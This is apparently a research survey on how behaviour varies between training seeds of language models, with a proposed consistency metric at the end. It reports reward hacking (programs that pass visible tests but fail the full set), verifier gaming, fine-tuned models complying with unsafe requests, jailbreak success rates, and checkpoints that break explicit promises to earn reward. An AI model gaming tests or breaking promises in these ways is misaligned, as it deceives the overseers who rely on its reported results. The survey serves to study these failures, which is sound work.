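A model that *reward hacks* earns reward without doing the intended task, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. *hacktrace* (2026) reports ten seeds at each of two values of a training coefficient, λ. With λ at 0, seven runs ended in hacking, two collapsed and passed no tests, and one counted as honest. The hacking runs passed at least 90% of the visible tests but under 2% of the full set. The honest run also failed, passing 8% of the visible tests and none of the full set.

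With λ at 10, two runs ended in hacking, one collapsed and seven stayed honest. Seven runs had ended in hacking at λ = 0, and Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.07 for the difference. A researcher with one run per setting would have seen hacking at λ = 0 and none at λ = 10 only 56% of the time. Choosing the λ = 10 run with the best visible score would also have been a mistake, because that run passed 92% of the visible tests but only 7% of the full set, while the honest runs passed between 23% and 45% of the full set.

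Runs also differ in when hacking begins. *SimHack* (2026) draws on 325 reinforcement-learning runs with 33 training recipes. It finds that the onset depends on the model's initial tendency to hack, the recipe, and chance during training, so it predicts a distribution of onset times for each recipe. If a developer stops every run at the same step, some models may already be hacking and others not.

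Bad behaviour can also be highly consistent across runs. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the average share of answers that passed the tests rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Both changes occurred in all five seeds. Chance may have made so little difference because 56% of the starting model's passing answers were already wrong.

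### Supervised fine-tuning

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless question-and-answer data with five seeds each. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests and measured the share that each one fulfilled. Fine-tuning increased this share in every setting, but how much depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, a 1B model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

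Part of that difference comes from random sampling, because Fraser and colleagues generated the answers at a temperature of 0.7. With 440 requests, this noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.02, so the scores from five tests of a single model would typically span 0.05 or less. The researchers did not measure how well the models did their intended task, so the study can't show whether harmfulness varied more than accuracy.

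In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught a model to reason in Greek using an adapter and three seeds, which set the adapter's initial weights and the order of the data. Accuracy was one of the less stable results across seeds.

| Seed | Accuracy | Answers missing the requested final line | Median length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 10% | 132 words |
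| 43 | 68.7% | 41% | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4% | 3% | 152 words |

All three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, but their accuracy differed by up to 7.7 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had been trying to interpret the effects of changes to the data or training recipe from single runs, and the largest of those effects was 6.3 points. They calculated that detecting even that effect would take about 11 seeds per recipe. The least accurate model also most often left out the final line that the scoring software looked for.

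Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that fine-tuning seeds had much less effect on which unsafe prompts succeed. They took 75 pretrained 1B models, three for each of 25 datasets, and fine-tuned each one twice, with different seeds. Each run used supervised fine-tuning, then a method that learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. They then sampled 20 answers per model to each of 3,212 *jailbreaks*, prompts that wrap a harmful request in text designed to get around a refusal.

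After correction for sampling noise, the prompts' success rates had an average correlation of 0.984 between pairs of models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and to 0.779 when the data differed too. The most successful jailbreak template was the same for both models in 67% of pairs with different fine-tuning seeds, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. Experiments that always start from the same pretrained model therefore leave out a large source of variation, which matters to a developer who pretrains a new version.

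Large effects are less vulnerable to differences between runs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took two checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3 and fine-tuned copies of each on invented documents about what the automated grader rewards. The later checkpoint broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when the documents favoured finishing the task over honesty, and 9% of the time when they favoured honesty. The earlier checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. A 9-point difference between seeds, the largest in the study by Fraser and colleagues, would barely affect the later checkpoint's 78-point gap but could account for more than half of the earlier checkpoint's 16-point gap.

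### Whether accuracy is more stable than other behaviour

The table compares studies that measured both task performance and some other behaviour. All standard deviations are in percentage points.

| Study | Training | Runs | Task performance | Other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 32B | Reinforcement learning | 3 | 0.2–0.5 | 0.7–3.3 (type of failure) |
| Feng and colleagues, 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 20 | 4.7 | 18.5 (admitting failure) |
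| Feng and colleagues, 7B | Reinforcement learning | 19 | 12.2 | 28.1 (admitting failure) |
| Feng and colleagues, 32B | Reinforcement learning | 8 | 10.6 | 23.8 (admitting failure) |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 36B | Supervised | 3 | 4.4 | 20.2 (missing final line), about 0 (language of reasoning) |

Task performance was more stable in every reinforcement-learning row, but the three-seed studies are weak evidence for this. With three runs, the 95% interval for a standard deviation extends from about half to six times the measured value, so for a measured standard deviation of 0.5 points it runs from about 0.3 to 3.1. The rows also differ in model, task and test, so comparing them can't show whether larger models are more consistent.

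The 20 runs by Feng and colleagues are much better evidence because they measured both rates in the same models. But admitting failure is only one behaviour, and another might have varied less between runs. Their control experiment suggests that runs differ more when the prompt doesn't determine what the model should do, which is a better explanation than a general contrast between accuracy and behaviour. They trained models on examples that sometimes contained the phrase "Thanks for the question", but nothing in the prompt indicated when to use it. After reinforcement learning, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0% to 90% between runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly.

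A behaviour's stability across runs therefore seems to depend on how precisely training specifies it. In Countdown, the reward specified solving the puzzle but not admitting failure. The supervised results from Greek also fit this explanation. Every reasoning example showed the model which language to use, and the language stayed stable even though accuracy varied.

### A proposal for applying R to prompts

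R could carry over to language models if researchers treated edited prompts as interventions and categories of answer as actions. The following procedure is a proposal, not an established method:

1. Fine-tune N models with the same pipeline and different incidental choices.
2. Choose K prompts that none of the models wrote or trained on.
3. Make M edited versions of each prompt and keep the original as the null intervention.
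4. Sample the same number of answers from every model to every version.
5. Sort the answers into categories, such as "admits failure", "claims success" and "neither".
6. Calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the models' category frequencies for each version.

An edit to a Countdown prompt might change the target to one that can't be made from the numbers, or add a statement that nobody will check the answer. Using frequencies prevents each model's own randomness from counting as disagreement between models.

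The scale would need adjusting, because the original formula divides the divergence by log2 N, a maximum it can reach only if every model can act differently. Suppose ten models receive an impossible puzzle, and their answers are sorted only by whether they admit failure. Five models admit failure 90% of the time and five do so 30% of the time. The divergence is 0.30 bits, so R is 0.91, which looks reassuring despite the 60-point difference. With two categories, the divergence can't exceed 1 bit, and dividing by 1 instead of log2 10 gives an R of 0.70. Sampling noise would still lower R slightly. With 30 answers per model, ten identical models that admit failure 60% of the time would average about 0.98 instead of 1.

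The result would depend strongly on the categories and the software that assigns them. In the jailbreak study, the automated judge put the average success rate at 53%, but an audit of its labels lowered this to 28%. A judge that misses refusals could hide real differences between models or create false ones, so researchers would need to check a sample of each model's answers by hand.

A first test would need no new training, because Chang and colleagues released the judge's labels for each prompt. Many of their jailbreaks place the same harmful request in different templates, which is already a form of intervention. A researcher could calculate R for three models that share a pretraining run and three that don't. R would also detect proportional differences in jailbreak success rates, which their correlations miss. If every jailbreak works exactly half as often on one model as on another,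 the correlation between the models is 1, but R is below 1.
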